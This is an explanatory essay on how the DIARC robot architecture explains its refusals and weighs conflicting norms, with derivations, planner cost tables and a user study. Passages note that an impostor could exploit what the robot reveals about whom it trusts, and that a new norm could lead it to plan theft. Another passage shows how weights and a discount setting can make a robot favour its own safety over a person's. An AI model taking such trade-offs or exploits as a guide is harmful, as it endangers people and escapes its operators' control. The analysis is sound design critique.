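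Harm that the designer didn't anticipate is harder to catch, because checking postconditions only confirms the results the designer expected. DIARC's code includes a stage called "verifying norms", separate from the one for verifying effects. Tufts HRI Lab's *Class NormCheckingActionContext* lists a method for checking violations but doesn't describe how it works. Any such check depends on what the robot can perceive. In another of Scheutz's examples, a robot vacuum cleaner starts to move while a cat is sitting on it, and the cat sprains its ankle jumping off. A DIARC robot could have "the cat is hurt" on its list of forbidden states, but its trace would still record the cleaning as a success unless one of its components could recognise a limping cat.

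## How a rejection gets its stated reason

When a check blocks a command, the robot's software already contains the statement that blocked it and, in most cases, the facts and rule behind that statement. In 2022 Scheutz and colleagues used these to build the robot's answer. The robot first acknowledges the request, which they treat as a general duty in any dialogue, then gives its reason in a "because" clause.

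They filmed four such dialogues with autonomous robots, a Nao and a PR2. They ran no user study, so the films show that the software can produce these answers but not what people think of them.

### From hand-written cases to the rule itself

Briggs and Scheutz's 2015 robot reasoned with the rules in its belief component but took its stated reasons for refusing from a separate, hand-written explanation function, so the two agree only as long as someone keeps them consistent. Suppose a designer deletes the rule that lets the robot decline unsafe goals but leaves the safety case in the explanation function. A visitor without authority then asks for something dangerous. The robot refuses because it has no obligation to the visitor, but if the function checks the safety case first, the robot will say it refused because of the danger. That reason is false, since the robot would do the same dangerous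 thing for a supervisor.

The 2022 robot can take its stated reason from the rule that led to the rejection. The conditions in the rule's "if" part, with the actual names filled in, become the "because" clause. A designer who adds a norm then doesn't need to write a separate explanation, provided that the language generator has words for the norm's predicates.

### Ravenna's mug

A person says, "Give me the mug, Andy." The robot answers that it should not, "because it belongs to Ravenna, and I need Ravenna's permission." The derivation runs as follows, with the notation tidied and the variables renamed:

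```
1  The request        want(human, did(self, give(human, mug)))
2  A stored fact      belongsTo(mug, ravenna)
3  A stored rule      belongsTo(Item, Owner)
                        ∧ ¬past(permitted(Owner, Agent, did(Agent, use(Item))))
                        ⇒ ¬isProper(did(Agent, use(Item)))
4  From 2 and 3       ¬isProper(did(self, use(mug)))
5  Precondition of    isProper(did(?actor, use(?object)))
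   giving
6  From 4 and 5       ¬permitted(did(self, give(human, mug)))
```

Under the rule in line 3, it is improper for an agent to use an item that has an owner unless the owner has at some time permitted that agent to use it. Ravenna owns the mug, and the robot has no record of any permission from Ravenna, so it concludes that it would be improper for it to use the mug. Giving something away has the precondition that using it is proper. Line 4 contradicts this precondition, so the robot concludes that it is not permitted to give the person the mug.

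The language generator turns line 6 into "I should not give you the mug." To give the reason, the software uses the two conditions of the rule in line 3. The first becomes "it belongs to Ravenna". The second is only that Ravenna has not given permission, but the generator phrases it as a need for Ravenna's permission, which helps the person know whom to ask.

Scheutz and colleagues describe the scene as a failure of authorization. The person may give the robot commands in general, but not this one without a third person's consent. In the software, though, the robot refuses because a precondition fails, just as it would if an object were out of reach. The robot can still say "should not" instead of "cannot" because this precondition concerns propriety and the conclusion is about permission.

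The rule, read literally, is stricter than the custom it represents, because the permission has to be for the robot. If Ravenna had told the speaker to help themselves to her mug, the robot would still lack permission to use it. The rule also has no exception for owners, so if Ravenna herself asked for the mug, the robot would tell her that it needed Ravenna's permission, unless another rule treated an owner's request as consent. A working system would need such a rule, but Scheutz and colleagues don't print one.

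### Releasing a knife

In another dialogue, the robot holds a knife while a person stands in front of it. The person tells it to raise its arms, and it does. Then the person says, "Now release the knife." The robot replies, "I should not release it, because releasing it is unsafe."

Two rules and a precondition produce this refusal:

```
raised(Agent, arms) ∧ holding(Agent, knife) ∧ infront(Agent, Person) ∧ human(Person)
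    ⇒ hasEffect(did(Agent, releaseObject(knife)), possible(did(harm(Agent, Person))))

∃Person: hasEffect(did(Agent, Action), possible(did(harm(Agent, Person))))
    ⇒ isUnsafe(did(Agent, Action))

Precondition of every action:   ¬isUnsafe(did(Agent, Action))
```

The robot's arms are up, it is holding the knife, and a human is in front of it, so releasing the knife might harm that human under the first rule. Anything that might harm someone is unsafe under the second rule. Every action has the precondition that it is not unsafe, so the release can't start.

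The robot's answer gives only the end of this chain, leaving out the possible harm and the facts from which it follows. As the table shows, the mug answer goes one step further back.

| | Mug | Knife |
|---|---|---|
| The statement that blocks the action | Using the mug is improper | **Releasing the knife is unsafe** |
| What that follows from | **It is Ravenna's, and she has not given permission** | Releasing it might harm the person |
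| What that follows from in turn | Nothing further, as these are the robot's stored facts and a missing permission | The arms are raised, the knife is in the robot's hand, and a person is in front |

*Bold marks the statements that the robot puts into words.*

If the robot had chosen its reason for the knife the way it did for the mug, it would have said that releasing the knife could harm the person. The knife approach, applied to the mug, would have led it to say only that using the mug was improper, and the person would have had to ask why. Scheutz and colleagues describe the stated reasons as root causes, but they don't give a general rule for how far back the robot should trace a reason.

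They defend the short answer about the knife for its brevity, and say the robot could mention the harm if someone asked why releasing the knife was unsafe. They also cite empirical work by Thielstrom and colleagues (2020) on DIARC's failure explanations as evidence for leaving out the intermediate steps. However, a refusal on safety grounds may call for a different amount of detail than a failed action. When a gripper jams, a person mostly needs to know what to repair, but someone told that an action is unsafe may want to know who it could harm.

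The robot's one-word reason is probably enough for someone who can see a blade in front of their face, but it is less useful to someone who wants the robot to let go of the knife. Under the printed rule, the danger exists only while the robot's arms are raised. The command "Lower your arms" would therefore remove the obstacle, but the robot's answer doesn't mention its arms.

### The squat and the step backwards

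In the squat dialogue, the robot has wheels and no legs. A person asks, "Andy, can you do a squat?" This could be a question about ability or a request, but the robot doesn't have to decide which because the answer is the same. It has no definition of a squat and says it doesn't know how to do one. The person then teaches it the steps: raise your arms, crouch down, stand up, lower your arms. The robot says "Okay" to each and stores the steps as a new script.

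When the person asks again, the robot finds the script but no record that it can squat. It therefore checks each step and its substeps, without attempting the movement, until it reaches one that it can't perform. It answers that it can't do a squat because it doesn't know how to crouch down, which is a more precise reason than the one it gave before.

In the fourth dialogue, a person tells the robot, "Walk backward." To meet the action's safety precondition, the robot must either have rear sensors or believe that the area behind it is safe. It has no rear sensors and finds no support for the belief. The robot mentions only the missing condition that Scheutz and colleagues call the most important, saying that it can't move back because it has no rear sensors.

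The missing part matters because of a safety requirement, which that answer leaves out. The answer also leaves out the easier remedy. Nobody can fit a sensor during a conversation, but someone the robot trusts could tell it that the way is clear. The person in the film tries this unprompted, telling the robot that the area behind it is safe. The robot replies that it can't know this "because I do not trust you."

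### Who can change what the robot believes

DIARC treats believing a statement as something that a speaker wants the robot to do. The person's assurance becomes:

```
want(human, did(self, believeFact(human, self, safe(area(behind(self))))))
```

Believing is thus an action, like giving or releasing, and can have preconditions. Robot A can believe a fact on B's word only if `trust(A, B)` holds. In the film, the robot has no evidence that it should trust the speaker, so the precondition fails. The robot doesn't adopt the belief, and the step backwards stays blocked. DIARC uses the same mechanism to explain refusals to believe and refusals to act.

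The requirement applies to facts that the robot can't verify. It adds a check missing from Briggs and Scheutz's account of the 2015 demonstration, which describes no check on the person who promised to catch the robot. It also protects norms unrelated to movement. Without it, anyone who wanted Ravenna's mug could say that Ravenna had agreed, and the robot would have no reason to refuse.

Authority and trust are separate. The person in the film may order the robot to walk, but is not trusted to tell it what is behind it. This makes sense in a workplace, where a new supervisor may give orders before anyone knows how reliable their reports are. But the trust requirement would not apply if the same person ordered the robot to do something that no rule marks as dangerous.

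The printed predicate also makes trust all or nothing, because it has no argument for the topic. A robot that trusts a nurse about medicines will trust her equally about whether the floor behind it is clear. The predicate also doesn't distinguish honesty from competence. Scheutz and colleagues take trust to imply that the robot believes the person's information is truthful, but an honest person may be wrong because they haven't checked.

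### How much to say

Scheutz and colleagues want the robot's answers to be transparent, meaning that they give the listener an accurate picture of what the robot can do, what it intends and what constrains it. They argue that stating the whole derivation would defeat this purpose, because the listener might no longer see which part mattered.

It's hard to decide in advance how detailed an explanation should be. Frasca and colleagues met this problem when they let people ask a DIARC robot what it was doing. Going to the break room might include opening a door, which itself includes several movements, and it isn't clear which level a person wants to hear about. Their robot reports the top level. In the squat refusal, the robot instead names the step it can't perform, because "I cannot do a squat" wouldn't explain why.

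Briggs and colleagues expect that a refusal will work only if it is brief when time is short, and that it will need to be direct when serious harm is possible. Arnold and colleagues point out that people in a hospital room can't wait for a full audit of the robot's software, and that the robot has other tasks besides explaining itself.

A study of another robot suggests that no single level of detail suits every failure. In *Effects of Explanation Strategies to Resolve Failures in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues, 2023), people and a robot filled a shelf together, and the robot sometimes failed and needed help. Its explanations varied in whether they covered the failed action, its cause and what had happened before. How well people resolved a failure depended on both its type and the level of explanation, and their satisfaction depended partly on what the robot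 had told them in earlier rounds. A DIARC robot that chose its level of detail by a fixed rule would not account for the type of failure or for its earlier explanations.

Scheutz and colleagues call the robot's answer about trust "painfully transparent" and concede that it might offend. A robot can admit ignorance or error without embarrassment because it has no reputation to protect, but the listener does have one. The English sentence "I do not trust you" is also harsher than the logic behind it, because it suggests that the robot has considered the person's character and judged them untrustworthy, when it only lacks evidence that it should trust them.

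They propose a longer version, in which the robot would say that it can believe facts only from a specific set of people. This makes it clearer that the robot is following a procedure. A roboticist who already knows this might prefer the short version. They say experiments should determine which version suits which listener.

The other three answers are about what the robot should or can do, and don't accuse the speaker of anything. Avoiding an accusation isn't always best. In their experiment comparing rebukes with questions, Briggs and colleagues also asked the 58 viewers how harsh the robot was. The viewers found it too harsh when it rebuked a player for asking for a hint in a board game. They found it not harsh enough when it only questioned a request to look in someone's wallet, though the evidence for this was weaker. The 2022 derivations don't include how serious a violation is, so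 the robot can't use them to adjust its tone.

Briggs and colleagues also describe a mechanism that could make such adjustments. The robot would generate several wordings of the same message and rank them by criteria such as politeness. It would then combine the rankings, weighting each criterion according to the situation. Nobody has settled how to set the weights, though the robot might learn them from remarks such as "That was rude!"

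An informative answer can also help an attacker. Scheutz and colleagues admit that their system would tell an untrusted person whom it trusts, if that person asked. An impostor could then gain control over the robot's beliefs by imitating a trusted person's voice or stealing whatever else the robot uses to identify people. Even ordinary refusals contain information an attacker could use. In the mug answer, the robot names the person whose consent an impostor would have to fake, and in the answer about sensors, it reveals a gap in what it can sense.

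Politeness and security conflict here. The gentler answer about trust softens the rejection by revealing more about how the robot works, including that it has a list of trusted people. Scheutz and colleagues suggest rules about what the robot may tell to whom, based on DIARC's existing distinction between trusted and untrusted sources. In 2022 they were still investigating how to do this.

### What a faithful reason does and doesn't guarantee

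Scheutz and colleagues contrast their robot with systems that have no access to their own workings and can only rationalize their behavior afterwards. Arnold and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example from the philosophy of science. One can calculate a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, but the shadow doesn't explain the height. Similarly, an account that fits what a robot did may not explain why the robot did it.

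The mug answer passes a stricter test, in that both conditions in its "because" clause made a difference. If Ravenna had given the robot permission, or if the mug had not been hers, the rule would not have applied and this block would have disappeared. This is good evidence that the answer is faithful, and the 2015 explanation function couldn't guarantee as much.

The robot stops at the first check that fails, so the person might not get the mug even after Ravenna agrees, because a later check might fail too. If the mug were full of hot coffee, for example, the robot might next refuse on grounds of safety. The reason it states is a real obstacle, but it doesn't tell the listener that there may be others.

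A faithful reason can also mislead. The wheeled robot says that it doesn't know how to crouch down, which accurately reports a gap in its knowledge base, but the underlying problem is that it has no legs. A helpful person might try to teach it to crouch, and fail. If the designer had stored the fact that the robot can't crouch, the robot would have said so. The quality of the reason therefore depends on what someone thought to record, even when the inference is correct.

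When told to raise its arms, the robot lifts a knife in front of a human and says "Okay", because it can't derive any violation from its rules. The rule about releasing things mentions only knives, so as printed it wouldn't stop the robot from dropping a hammer. If a robot gives good reasons for refusing, people may assume it has equally good reasons for complying, when it may just have no rule against what it was told to do.

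Mistakes can also enter earlier. The robot might have misunderstood what the speaker wanted, a case Scheutz and colleagues mention but leave aside. Its perceptions might also be wrong, or its facts out of date. If Ravenna gave the mug away last week, the robot will accurately report what it believes, but the belief will be false.

Even so, a truthful report of a false belief is useful because it shows the listener where the mistake is. Someone who hears that the mug belongs to Ravenna can reply that it no longer does. The short answer about the knife makes this kind of correction harder. If the robot had mistaken a coat stand for a person, someone standing behind the robot would notice the error on hearing "because you are in front of me", but not on hearing "unsafe". A short answer therefore does the most harm when the robot is wrong, which the robot can't detect.

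The trust requirement also applies to correcting the error. A visitor who knows that Ravenna gave away the mug can tell the robot, but it will go on believing that the mug is hers unless it trusts the visitor or can check for itself.

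## How conflicting norms are weighed and the choice is justified

A DIARC robot that refuses to hand over Ravenna's mug can do nothing instead without breaking a norm. A cleaning robot that finds broken glass on the floor has no such option, because vacuuming up the glass would damage the robot and leaving it there would let someone get hurt. DIARC's lists of forbidden actions and states would rule out both choices without ranking them. The 2015 system left such dilemmas to an ethical reasoner.

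In *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) give each norm a weight and allow the agent to break norms. The agent looks for the behaviour whose violations have the lowest total weight. Later papers from the same laboratory at Tufts enabled the agent to answer questions about why it chose as it did.

### Why conflicts defeat simpler methods

Kasenberg and Scheutz define a conflict between two norms as a case where an agent has an obligation to do one thing and an obligation to do another but can't do both. Standard logics of obligation combine the two into an obligation to do both, which is impossible. Since anything follows from an impossibility, the agent ends up with an obligation to do everything, a result logicians call normative explosion. They can prevent this only by weakening some other principle that seems obvious, such as the principle that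 nobody has an obligation to do what they can't do.

Earlier probabilistic planners looked for the behaviour most likely to satisfy all the requirements. If the requirements conflict, that likelihood is zero whatever the agent does, so a plan that leaves crumbs on the carpet scores the same as one that injures someone.

Kasenberg and Scheutz start from the idea that when two obligations conflict and one is stronger, the agent has permission to leave the weaker one unfulfilled. This permission comes from comparing the strength of the two obligations, whereas under DIARC's 2015 goal-adoption rule any permission defeats any obligation.

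### Norms as statements about time

The planner has to check norms against a whole course of action, so Kasenberg and Scheutz write them in linear temporal logic, which adds a few operators to ordinary logic. `G` means "always", `F` means "eventually", `X` means "at the next step" and `U` means "until". Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner with four norms. In the formulas, → means "if ... then".

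| Norm | Formula | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all rooms clean | `G roomsClean` | 1 |
| Don't interrupt people who are talking | `∀h. G (human(h) → (¬talk(r) U ¬talking(h)))` | 5 |
| Don't get damaged | `G ¬robotDamaged` | 200 |
| Don't injure people or let them be injured | `∀x. G (human(x) → ¬injured(x))` | 40,000 |

The formulas contain no symbol for obligation. The planner treats every formula on the list as something the agent ought to make true.

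At each step the agent chooses a physical action and also decides, for each norm, whether to keep it or suspend it. Keeping a norm is free, and suspending it for one step costs its weight. The violation cost of a course of action is the sum over all steps:

```
violation cost  =  Σ  γ^t × (total weight of the norms suspended at step t)
```

The discount factor γ is a number below 1 that makes later violations count for less. Kasenberg and Scheutz set it to 0.99, so a violation 100 steps from now counts about 37% as much as the same violation now. Without discounting, a robot that had to keep breaking some norm indefinitely would face an infinite penalty whatever it did, and the planner could not compare its options.

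### Adding norms to a model of the world

This approach represents the world as a Markov decision process, which lists the possible states, the actions available in each state, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another. What happens next depends only on the present state and action.

Norms often depend on the past as well. For example, a robot may leave a shop with a watch only if it has paid for it. The planner therefore converts each norm into an automaton, a small state machine that tracks the past events relevant to that norm. It then builds a larger decision process, in which each state consists of a state of the world and the current state of every automaton. Each action consists of a physical action and a choice to keep or suspend each norm. When the agent suspends a norm, that norm's automaton stays in the same state, as if the step had not taken place.

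The planner uses value iteration to find the behaviour with the lowest expected cost. This standard method repeatedly revises its estimate of the lowest expected cost from each state until the estimates settle. The result is a policy, which gives the agent an action for every state it might reach, including states it reaches through bad luck. The planner computes the policy once, before the agent moves. During execution, the agent reviews its history at each step and works out which past suspensions would best explain what has happened since.

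### A wet floor and a sleeping patient

For example, a ward robot might have two norms: the floor should always be dry (weight 1), and the robot should never make a noise while the patient is asleep (weight 6). The floor is wet and the patient is asleep. Mopping is noisy and takes one step, during which the floor still counts as wet. This example uses γ = 0.9 to keep the numbers small.

| Course of action | Cost of wet floor | Cost of noise | Total |
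|---|---|---|---|
| Mop at once | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Wait, and the patient wakes after 3 steps | 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 = 3.44 | 0 | 3.44 |
| Wait, and the patient wakes after 12 steps | 7.46 | 0 | 7.46 |
| Never mop | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The robot waits if the patient is about to wake and mops at once if the patient will sleep for another 12 steps. If it assigns equal probability to these two waking times, waiting has an expected cost of 5.45, and it waits.

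As a side effect, discounting limits the total penalty for an endless violation to the norm's weight divided by 1 − γ, which is 10 in the last row. If the weight of the noise norm rose from 6 to 10, the penalty for mopping at once would be 11, so the robot would leave the floor wet however long the patient slept.

### What the simulated vacuum cleaner did

Kasenberg and Scheutz tested their planner in a simulation with two rooms, a human and a robot. At each step, the human moves to the other room with a probability of 0.125, and in most scenarios the human keeps making messes. The robot has a limited battery, which it can recharge at a dock, and can take only a limited amount of damage.

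| Scenario | Costs | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cleaning, with only the cleaning norm | The rooms can't always be clean | Cleaned for as long as it could, recharged, and started again |
| A puddle that would damage the robot but will evaporate in three steps | Wait: 2.97. Vacuum: 200 | Waited, and cleaned the other room if the human made a mess there |
| Broken glass, and the robot can't warn anyone | Ignore for one step: at least 5,001. Vacuum: 200 | Vacuumed up the glass and damaged itself |
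| Broken glass, and the robot can warn a human who is on the phone | Warn and leave the glass: 103.96. Vacuum: 200 | Interrupted the call and left the glass |

In the ordinary cleaning scenario, the robot has only one norm, but it can't always obey it. It stops cleaning for a while because an empty battery would end its cleaning for good. A robot with a strict rule that the rooms must always be clean would have no acceptable plan.

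The 5,001 is the cleaning norm's weight of 1 plus the injury weight of 40,000 times the 0.125 probability that the human walks in. The 103.96 is a penalty of 3.96 for interrupting the call plus a discounted penalty of 100 for leaving the room dirty forever. The 3.96 is 5 × 0.99 × 0.8, because the robot needs one step to reach the human, and the probability that the human will still be talking is 0.8.

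That 100 depends entirely on γ. If Kasenberg and Scheutz had set γ to 0.996 instead of 0.99, the figure for leaving the glass would have been about 254, and the robot would have vacuumed it up and damaged itself. This apparently technical setting therefore determines whether the robot protects itself or clears the floor. Kasenberg and Scheutz concede that discounting future wrongs is debatable. Averaging over all time would avoid the discounting, but temporary violations would then count for nothing.

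The weights also create trade-offs that a designer may not have intended. Suppose the chance of an injury from the glass is p at every step. The total penalty for leaving the glass forever is then 100 × (1 + 40,000p), which is less than 200 when p is below 1 in 40,000. A robot that couldn't warn anyone would therefore accept that small risk to a person at every step from then on to avoid damaging itself once.

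All four choices look sensible, but they follow from numbers that Kasenberg and Scheutz picked for the example. The researchers did not ask people what the robot should have done.

### Priorities

*Generating Explanations for Temporal Logic Planner Decisions* (Kasenberg, Thielstrom and Scheutz, 2020) describes a later version of the planner that gives each norm a priority as well as a weight. Avoiding lower-priority violations, however many, never justifies violating a higher-priority norm, and weights matter only between norms of equal priority. Arnold and colleagues illustrate this by noting that nobody would kill a party guest to avoid forgetting the guest's name, however often they might forget it.

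Priorities keep the planner from trading a person's injury against damage to the robot. But when outcomes are uncertain, the planner compares expected violations, so the slightest difference in the chance of a high-priority violation outweighs any difference in lower-priority violations. A robot that ranked preventing human injury above all else might never leave its dock, since moving always carries some risk.

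The later planner also treats a norm as either broken or unbroken, however long the violation lasts. This makes sense for a ban on theft but not for `G roomsClean`, because the first mess breaks the norm permanently and the robot then has nothing to gain from cleaning. A designer would have to rewrite the duty, for example as a separate requirement to clean up each mess.

### A robot that can afford only one thing

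The work on explanation uses a simpler scene. Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions*, imagine a robot that has gone shopping for its owner. The shop sells a pair of glasses and a watch. The owner wants both, but the robot has money for only one. It could also walk out without paying. It has two norms:

```
∀x. G ¬(leave ∧ holding(x) ∧ ¬bought(x))      priority 1
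∀x. F (leave ∧ holding(x))                    priority 0
```

The upper formula forbids the robot from leaving with anything it has not bought, and the lower one requires it to leave with everything. Both are written in violation enumeration language (VEL), an extension of temporal logic that can count violations object by object. Each stolen item therefore adds one violation of the upper norm, and each item left behind adds one violation of the lower.

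The robot can't obey both norms fully. Its best plan is to pick up one item, buy it and leave, which breaks the low-priority norm once. In the published dialogues it buys the glasses.

A person can ask the robot what rules it follows, what it did and which rules it broke. The robot answers these factual questions by listing norms, actions or violations. When asked which rules it broke, it reports that it did not leave with the watch.

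A "why" question takes more work, because the robot has to consider what else it could have done. There are four possible results.

| Question | What the software finds | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Why didn't you buy anything? | The robot did buy something | It bought the glasses |
| Why didn't you buy everything? | No course of action would have achieved this | It was impossible |
| Why did you buy the glasses? | Buying the watch would have been just as good | It could have avoided this without breaking more important rules |
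| Why did you not leave the store while holding everything? | Only theft would have achieved this | It could have, but only by breaking more important rules |

The robot had no normative reason to buy the glasses rather than the watch, and its answer about the purchase doesn't include a made-up one.

The answer about impossibility is less helpful. The software establishes that no plan would work but doesn't look for the cause, so the robot can't tell its owner that it was short of money, even if the owner would gladly have given it more.

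### One question from start to finish

The question about leaving with everything passes through these steps:

1. The parser turns the question into `Why ∃x. G ¬(leave ∧ holding(x))`. In words, why is there something that the robot never left the store holding?
2. The software checks this against what the robot did. It left without the watch, so the premise is true. If the premise had been false, the robot would have corrected it and stopped there.
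3. The planner looks for any course of action that would make the premise false, which means leaving with both items. One exists, because the robot can walk out without paying.
4. The planner temporarily adds "leave with both items" as a norm, at a priority above the ban on theft, and plans again. The cheapest plan is to pick up both items, buy the watch and leave. This is the counterfactual, the best that the robot could have done if it had acted as the question suggests.
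5. The software compares the two courses of action. The real one left the watch behind. The counterfactual steals the glasses, which is worse because the ban on theft has the higher priority.
6. The language generator produces the answer. The robot says that it could have left with everything, "but that would have broken more important rules."

In the counterfactual, the robot steals only one item, although it could have stolen both. This makes the comparison fair, because almost any choice would look good compared with the worst alternative.

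The robot keeps the comparison in memory so that the person can ask follow-up questions. If they ask how it would have carried out the counterfactual, it lists the actions. If they ask which rules it would have broken, it says that it would have left with glasses it hadn't bought. If they then ask why that would have been worse, it compares the stolen glasses with the missing watch.

The 2020 paper by Kasenberg and colleagues adds a way to prove that a course of action breaks a norm. The software finds the smallest set of facts that would convince someone who understood the norm but hadn't seen what happened. To prove a theft, it is enough to show that, at a single moment, the robot has left, is holding the object, and has not bought it. The spoken answers don't yet use these proofs.

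### Turning formulas into English

A formula translated word for word makes a poor sentence. The generator of Kasenberg and colleagues handles the ban on theft like this:

```
1   ∀x. G ¬(leave ∧ holding(x) ∧ ¬bought(x))
2   ¬∃x. F (leave ∧ holding(x) ∧ ¬bought(x))
3   not [ I eventually leave the store while holding x, which I have not bought ]
4   I must not leave the store while holding anything which I have not bought
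```

Line 2 means the same as line 1, because "always not" is the same as "not ever". Moving the negation to the front lets it attach to the main verb later.

To produce line 3, the generator selects the main verb by ranking positive predicates above negative ones, and actions above continuing or completed states. "Leave" therefore becomes the verb, "holding" goes into a "while" phrase, and "not bought" goes into a "which" clause about the object. In line 4, the generator replaces the variable with "anything", drops "eventually" because English speakers normally leave it out, and uses "must" to mark the sentence as a rule.

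The method handles only VEL formulas with a single "always" or "eventually" applied to predicates joined by "and", with "not" where needed. The washroom norm that Jackson and colleagues gave their planner would fit this pattern after a small rearrangement, but the vacuum cleaner's norm about interrupting people would not, because it contains "until". The planner can therefore follow some norms that the generator can't put into English. Kasenberg and colleagues doubt that every VEL formula has a coherent English version.

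### What readers thought of the answers

Kasenberg and colleagues tested the answers with 89 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each person read five short transcripts of conversations with the shopping robot, in one of three versions:

- The full version used the software's real output, including the answers to follow-up questions.
- The literal version had the same content, but with formulas translated word for word, as in "For every thing, eventually leave the store and holding thing".
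- The brief version had hand-written answers that mentioned no particular norm, such as "The alternative was impossible."

After each transcript, participants used a five-point scale to rate their agreement with three statements: that they understood what the robot was trying to communicate (intelligibility), that they understood how it made decisions (mental model), and that they trusted its ability to obey norms in a principled way (trust).

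| Measure | Full against literal | Full against brief | Overall effect of version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligibility | Better (p < .001) | Better (p < .001) | F(2,86) = 14.26, ηp² = .25 |
| Mental model | Better (p < .001) | Better (p = .001) | F(2,86) = 16.82, ηp² = .28 |
| Trust | Better (p = .004) | No clear difference (p = .060) | F(2,86) = 5.70, ηp² = .12 |

*ηp² measures how much of the variation in ratings goes with the version people read.*

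The full version did best on intelligibility and mental model, with large effects. It clearly beat only the literal version on trust. The 2019 paper nevertheless concludes that the study confirmed the prediction that the full version would produce more trust than either alternative. The 2020 paper corrects this and reports a trust advantage over only one of them.

The comparison with the literal version is easier to interpret than the one with the brief version, because only the wording differs. It shows that people prefer readable English to half-translated logic, which is unsurprising but supports the generator. The brief version names no norms, describes no alternative action and has no follow-up questions, so the study can't show which of these people missed.

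Kasenberg and colleagues warn against taking the study as evidence for the explanation algorithm. The versions differed mainly in how they worded the algorithm's results. None used a different method of finding reasons, such as citing the last rule that applied.

The mental-model question also measured whether people *felt* they understood the robot. Someone can agree that they do and still be wrong about what the robot would do next. A stronger test would have described a new situation, such as a shop with three items and money for two, and asked participants to predict the robot's choice.

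### Changing the norms by talking

If an answer reveals a norm that the person dislikes, they can change it. In *Engaging in Dialogue about an Agent's Norms and Behaviors*, Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues (2019) extended DIARC's language understanding to allow this. Instructions with "you must" or "you must not" add a norm, while those with "you don't have to" or "you may" remove one.

When someone tells the robot "You may leave the store", it deletes its norm against leaving, if it has one, and keeps no record that anyone gave permission. In DIARC's 2015 rules, by contrast, a permission leaves the obligation in place.

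A person can also try out a change. If they say "Suppose you didn't have to leave the store while holding everything," the robot works out that it would have walked out without breaking any rules. If the person likes this result, they can say "Make it so" to apply the change. This is an easy way to discover that a norm has an effect its author didn't intend.

The robot applies new norms to its past behaviour. In one dialogue, a person tells the robot after the shopping trip that it must not leave the store. When the person then asks which rules it broke, the robot includes leaving the store, although no such rule existed at the time. The answer is correct under the robot's current norms, but a listener could easily think that it had knowingly disobeyed.

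New norms also automatically take priority over older ones. Suppose someone tells a robot that can afford only one item, "You must leave the store while holding the glasses and the watch." That norm would outrank the ban on theft, so the robot would plan to steal the other item. The speaker wouldn't have to mention stealing or know that the ban existed. Kasenberg and colleagues suggest that the robot could instead describe what it would do with the new norm at various priorities and ask which the person wants. They also raise the possibility of letting only trusted people remove norms and making some moral norms permanent, though the system had none of these safeguards in 2019.

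### Explaining in time

People often want an explanation while something is still happening. Arnold and colleagues cite a patrol robot near Los Angeles that advised people on a public boardwalk not to litter. When a fight broke out, a bystander pressed the robot's buttons to try to reach the police, but the buttons didn't call them and the robot continued its rounds. If the robot had promptly said what it could and couldn't do, the bystander would have looked for help elsewhere sooner.

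When time is short, the robot begins with a brief reply that is accurate but imprecise, such as "That would have broken more important rules." This takes two seconds to say, and a person in a hurry can stop there. If the person asks follow-up questions, the robot can answer them without planning again because it has stored the comparison.

The slow part of answering a "why" question about the shop is the planning the robot does before it speaks. The planner must check whether the premise could have been false and, if so, plan a complete alternative with one more norm than before. The vacuum cleaner plans before it starts to move, but here someone waits while the robot plans. Arnold and colleagues give no response times and did no study with people, so their case for explaining in time rests on argument and a worked example.

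The robot also speaks about its norms only when asked, expects questions in set forms, and has no model of what the person already knows. In an emergency, it would help more if the robot could give its reason unprompted. Arnold and colleagues imagine a hospital delivery robot that sounds an alarm normally too loud for the corridor and says, "This is an emergency," an announcement the present system could not decide to make.

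### How much of this runs on a robot

The planner connects to DIARC through DIARC's language processing. The 2017 vacuum cleaner was only simulated, using BURLAP, a software library for planning and learning, and Kasenberg and Scheutz don't mention DIARC when they describe it. By 2021 the explanation system was part of DIARC's language pipeline. The usual parser and pragmatics component process a question, and a new component finds the answer and passes it to the language generator.

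That new component contains a simulated shop, where the robot's actions take place. Arnold and colleagues don't describe any way for a plan to reach the Goal Manager or a robot's motors. So DIARC can talk about norm conflicts that the planner has resolved in simulation, but the published work doesn't show an autonomous robot resolving one in a physical environment. The 2019 justification paper leaves the use of a physical robot to future work.

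Using the explanation method on a real robot would take more than connecting the two, because the method assumes that every action has exactly one possible result, that the robot can observe everything relevant, and that it knows perfectly how the world works. A real robot might set out to buy the watch but drop and break it on the way to the till. There would then be many possible alternatives to compare, each with its own probability. Kasenberg and colleagues say it is unclear how a robot should explain a bad outcome that was mostly due to bad luck.

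### Computing cost

Even in simulation, the planner can handle only a few norms, because its running time grows exponentially with their number. In the vacuum cleaner's planner, each norm doubles the number of keep-or-suspend combinations for every physical action, so four norms give 16 combinations and 20 give more than a million. These figures don't include the possible positions of the robot or what is on the floor.

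The later planner has no keep-or-suspend choices, but it still tracks the state of every norm at once. On a conference poster about this work, Kasenberg, Thielstrom and Scheutz called the planner "impractical for nontrivial domains". There are far more than 20 human norms, so a usable system would need a way to select the few that matter in a given situation. Kasenberg and Scheutz suggest heuristics for this. But if a heuristic left out a relevant norm, the planner's result would look like a considered choice even though the robot had never weighed that norm.

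### Where the weights come from

DIARC's belief and affordance rules don't represent how strongly people demand a norm. Weights and priorities can represent this, but someone has to set their values. In the papers on planning and explanation, the researchers chose the values themselves.

Alternatively, the algorithm in Kasenberg and Scheutz's *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution* takes a set of norms and a record of an agent's behavior, and computes weights for how important each norm was to the agent. If a shopper who can't afford both items repeatedly leaves the watch behind, the algorithm gives the ban on theft more weight than the wish to have both.

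It is easier to infer from people's behaviour which of two norms they rank higher than how much higher they rank it. A shopper who never steals would act the same way whether they valued honesty twice as much as convenience or a thousand times as much. Observed behaviour also includes people's lapses. If most of the people a robot watched interrupted each other constantly, it would learn that interrupting hardly matters, even if those people would object when the robot did it.

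### Accurate reasons and good ones

The shopping robot's statement that theft would have broken a more important rule describes how the planner made the choice, but "more important" means only that one norm has a higher number than another.

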